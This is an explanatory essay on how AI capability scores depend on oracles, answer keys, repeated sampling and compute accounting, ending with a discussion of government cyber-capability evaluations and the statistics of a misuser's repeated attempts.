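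This argument supports including tools that people ordinarily have and counts against treating ordinary decoding as the only fair test. For example, a model that writes, runs and corrects a program has done what we ask of a programmer.

### Why an oracle is different

If the system boundary includes an oracle, a model that only guesses also gets credit for the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. With an oracle and unlimited tries, UNIFORM would eventually solve every problem that has a written solution. They conclude that very few claims about ability are true of UNIFORM, and that reliable success is better evidence of an ability than a single success.

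According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele makes a similar distinction between simple and intentional ability in people. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but an intentional ability also requires some control over the result. An oracle that searches a thousand samples can reveal a simple ability, but it can't show that the model had any control over which of its samples was right.

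A three-digit combination lock helps reconcile the two sides. Someone who doesn't know the combination can still open the lock by trying all 1,000 possibilities, because it opens only for the right one. Saying that a base model can solve a problem with an oracle is like saying that this person can open the lock, whereas saying that the model had a latent reasoning ability is closer to saying that they knew the combination.

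Paper and tests also can't produce the answer without the person, whereas an answer key already contains it. Harding and Sharadin reject the view that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. In their counterexample, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right sum without doing the addition, because the prompt supplied the answer. Using an answer key to select among samples creates the same problem, except that the information enters after the model has written its answers.

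Excluding answer keys doesn't settle whether the model can solve the 30 middle problems. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", a term they adapt for machines. A model that is right 1% of the time is not reliable on a single try, and a vote that favours a popular mistake doesn't make it reliable. It would be fair to call the ability latent if someone found a sampler, a prompt or a form of self-checking that reliably returned the right answers without outside information about them. Until then, it is more accurate to say that the model produces a right answer about once in a hundred tries. Training might raise that rate, but that is a prediction about a model with different parameters.

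### Three mismatches between a score and its use

The choice of boundary also affects how people spend money. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, considers a team that runs a question-answering service and must either buy a larger model or run its current one many times per question. A published study reports that repeated sampling scores higher for the same amount of computation. Emadi identifies three common reasons why this may not settle the team's decision:

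- The study counts a success before anything has chosen an answer, as pass@k does.
- The system in the study has information that a deployed system will lack, such as the answer key.
- The comparison omits costs, such as training the verifier that selects the answers.

Emadi separates generation from selection with a simple identity. If C is the chance that the samples include a right answer, and r is the chance that the selector picks a right answer when there is one, then the accuracy of the returned answer is

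A = C × r.

This can reverse the ranking of two systems. In one of Emadi's invented examples, each sample is right with probability 0.2 and uses one unit, and the team has 12 units per question. One selector uses 0.1 units per sample and has r = 0.65. Another uses 0.8 units per sample and has r = 0.95.

| Selector | Samples the team can afford | Chance that one is right | Returned answer is right |
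|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 10 | 89.3% | 58.0% |
| Better | 6 | 73.8% | 70.1% |

The system with the low-compute selector looks better at the oracle boundary, but the other system serves users better. The example assumes that r stays the same as the number of samples changes, which is often not true of real selectors.

The identity holds for each problem, but multiplying benchmark averages can give the wrong result. In the 100-problem example, the samples include a right answer 82% of the time. When they do, the vote picks it on nearly all of the 20 easiest problems and almost none of the other 80, so r averages 20%. The product of the averages is 16%, but the vote scores 20% because it selects well on the problems the model solves most often.

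### A record of how a score came about

Emadi proposes that researchers publish a "resource envelope", a nine-field record, with each score. They should note in the record any quantity that is unknown or deliberately left out, and explain how its omission affects the comparison. The table shows this record for the pass@1024 of 82% in the 100-problem example.

| Field | Entry for the 82% score |
|---|---|
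| Task and outcome | 100 problems; success means at least one right answer |
| Development | Unknown |
| Run-time allowance | Up to 1,024 tries per problem |
| Run-time consumption | About 35,000 tries in total, if each search stops at the first right answer |
| Information access | The answer key, after every try |
| Mechanism | Independent samples from one model with fixed settings |
| Selection and stopping | The key chooses the answer and ends the search |
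| Accounting boundary | Includes the tries; excludes the cost of producing the key |
| Comparison protocol | A uniform guesser with the same tries and key would score 64% |

Readers who see the 82% alongside the record would not mistake it for the accuracy a user would get. Emadi accepts experiments that use an oracle to estimate what he calls assisted capability, provided they label the result and don't present it as what the system would achieve on its own.

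Emadi also fills in the record for a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who compared ways of using extra computation on MATH problems. They measured the accuracy of a single returned answer, so the first mismatch doesn't arise. Their main comparison used the answer key to sort the test questions by difficulty before choosing a strategy for each group. They also reported a version that used a trained verifier to sort the questions instead, which a deployed system could do.

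The computational savings are less clear. Snell and colleagues found that choosing the strategy by question difficulty matched the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N with up to four times less computation. But estimating the difficulty took 2,048 samples per question, which they acknowledged leaving out of the total. That is eight times the 256 samples in their largest search, so a system that estimated difficulty this way for every new question could easily use more computation than it saved. An estimate that required less computation might preserve the advantage, but the study doesn't provide the figures needed to tell.

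An unknown cost matters only if it could change the ranking. If system A appears to cost S less than system B, A remains at least as cheap unless its omitted costs exceed B's by more than S. A team can often estimate whether they do without knowing every cost exactly.

Emadi draws the evidence that the mismatches recur from a selection of studies and doesn't count how often each one occurs. Nobody has yet tested whether the record improves decisions or is worth the effort of filling in. The record shows readers which boundary a study used, but not which one is right for a claim about ability.

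### Risk assessment and users with their own verifier

Underestimating a model can be the more serious mistake in risk assessment, whereas someone who buys a model for ordinary work mainly needs to avoid overestimating it. The user of concern may make many attempts and may not need an answer key, because they can see whether a program works. Harding and Sharadin distinguish between what a model can do and what a user can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware with a model that can't reliably create it alone. They add that even one success may be a concern for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, so the required reliability depends on the ability.

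*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps a model to learn whether its answers are right. Most of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They allowed six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 999 submissions per task. In one condition the model learned whether each submission was correct, and in the other it learned only that the system had saved its answer. The table shows how many percentage points the models gained after their first submission.

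| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with correctness feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where outside verifiers already exist, such as for running code and formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. The largest benefit was on Humanity's Last Exam, where a real user would be least likely to have the feedback.

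Even the condition without feedback used an oracle for scoring, because an attempt counted as solved if any of its submissions was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had one. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Patients asking for medical advice have no physician's rubric for choosing the best of several replies.

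For part of their analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two of five independent attempts, to exclude lucky successes. Whether this works depends on how many submissions each attempt allows. If a model can submit 999 different three-digit answers and is told whether each is correct, guessing would almost always meet the requirement. The models made 90% of their gains on Humanity's Last Exam within 13 submissions, and with that many, guessing a three-digit answer would meet the requirement less than 0.2% of the time.

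Cybersecurity is closer to the case where the user has a natural verifier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulation in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

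A 30% success rate is poor for a product that needs to be dependable. But if attempts are independent and can be repeated without penalty, ten attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. If the 30% rate is itself estimated from only ten attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success about half the time.

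Outside a simulation, however, failed attempts may alert defenders. AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. Suppose each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and half of all failures lead defenders to end the attack permanently. The attacker then has at most about a 46% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it plans. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but that the tests could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

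A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six completions on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement alone, since two versions that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons.

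Small samples are even less reassuring when every attempt fails. After ten failures in ten attempts, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level, and at that rate a user with ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To support a claim that a model is safe from such a user, evaluators need to make many more attempts than the user could. They also need to account for the user's budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results obtained with a lot of computation indicate what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results obtained with little computation are more relevant to misuse by people with fewer resources.
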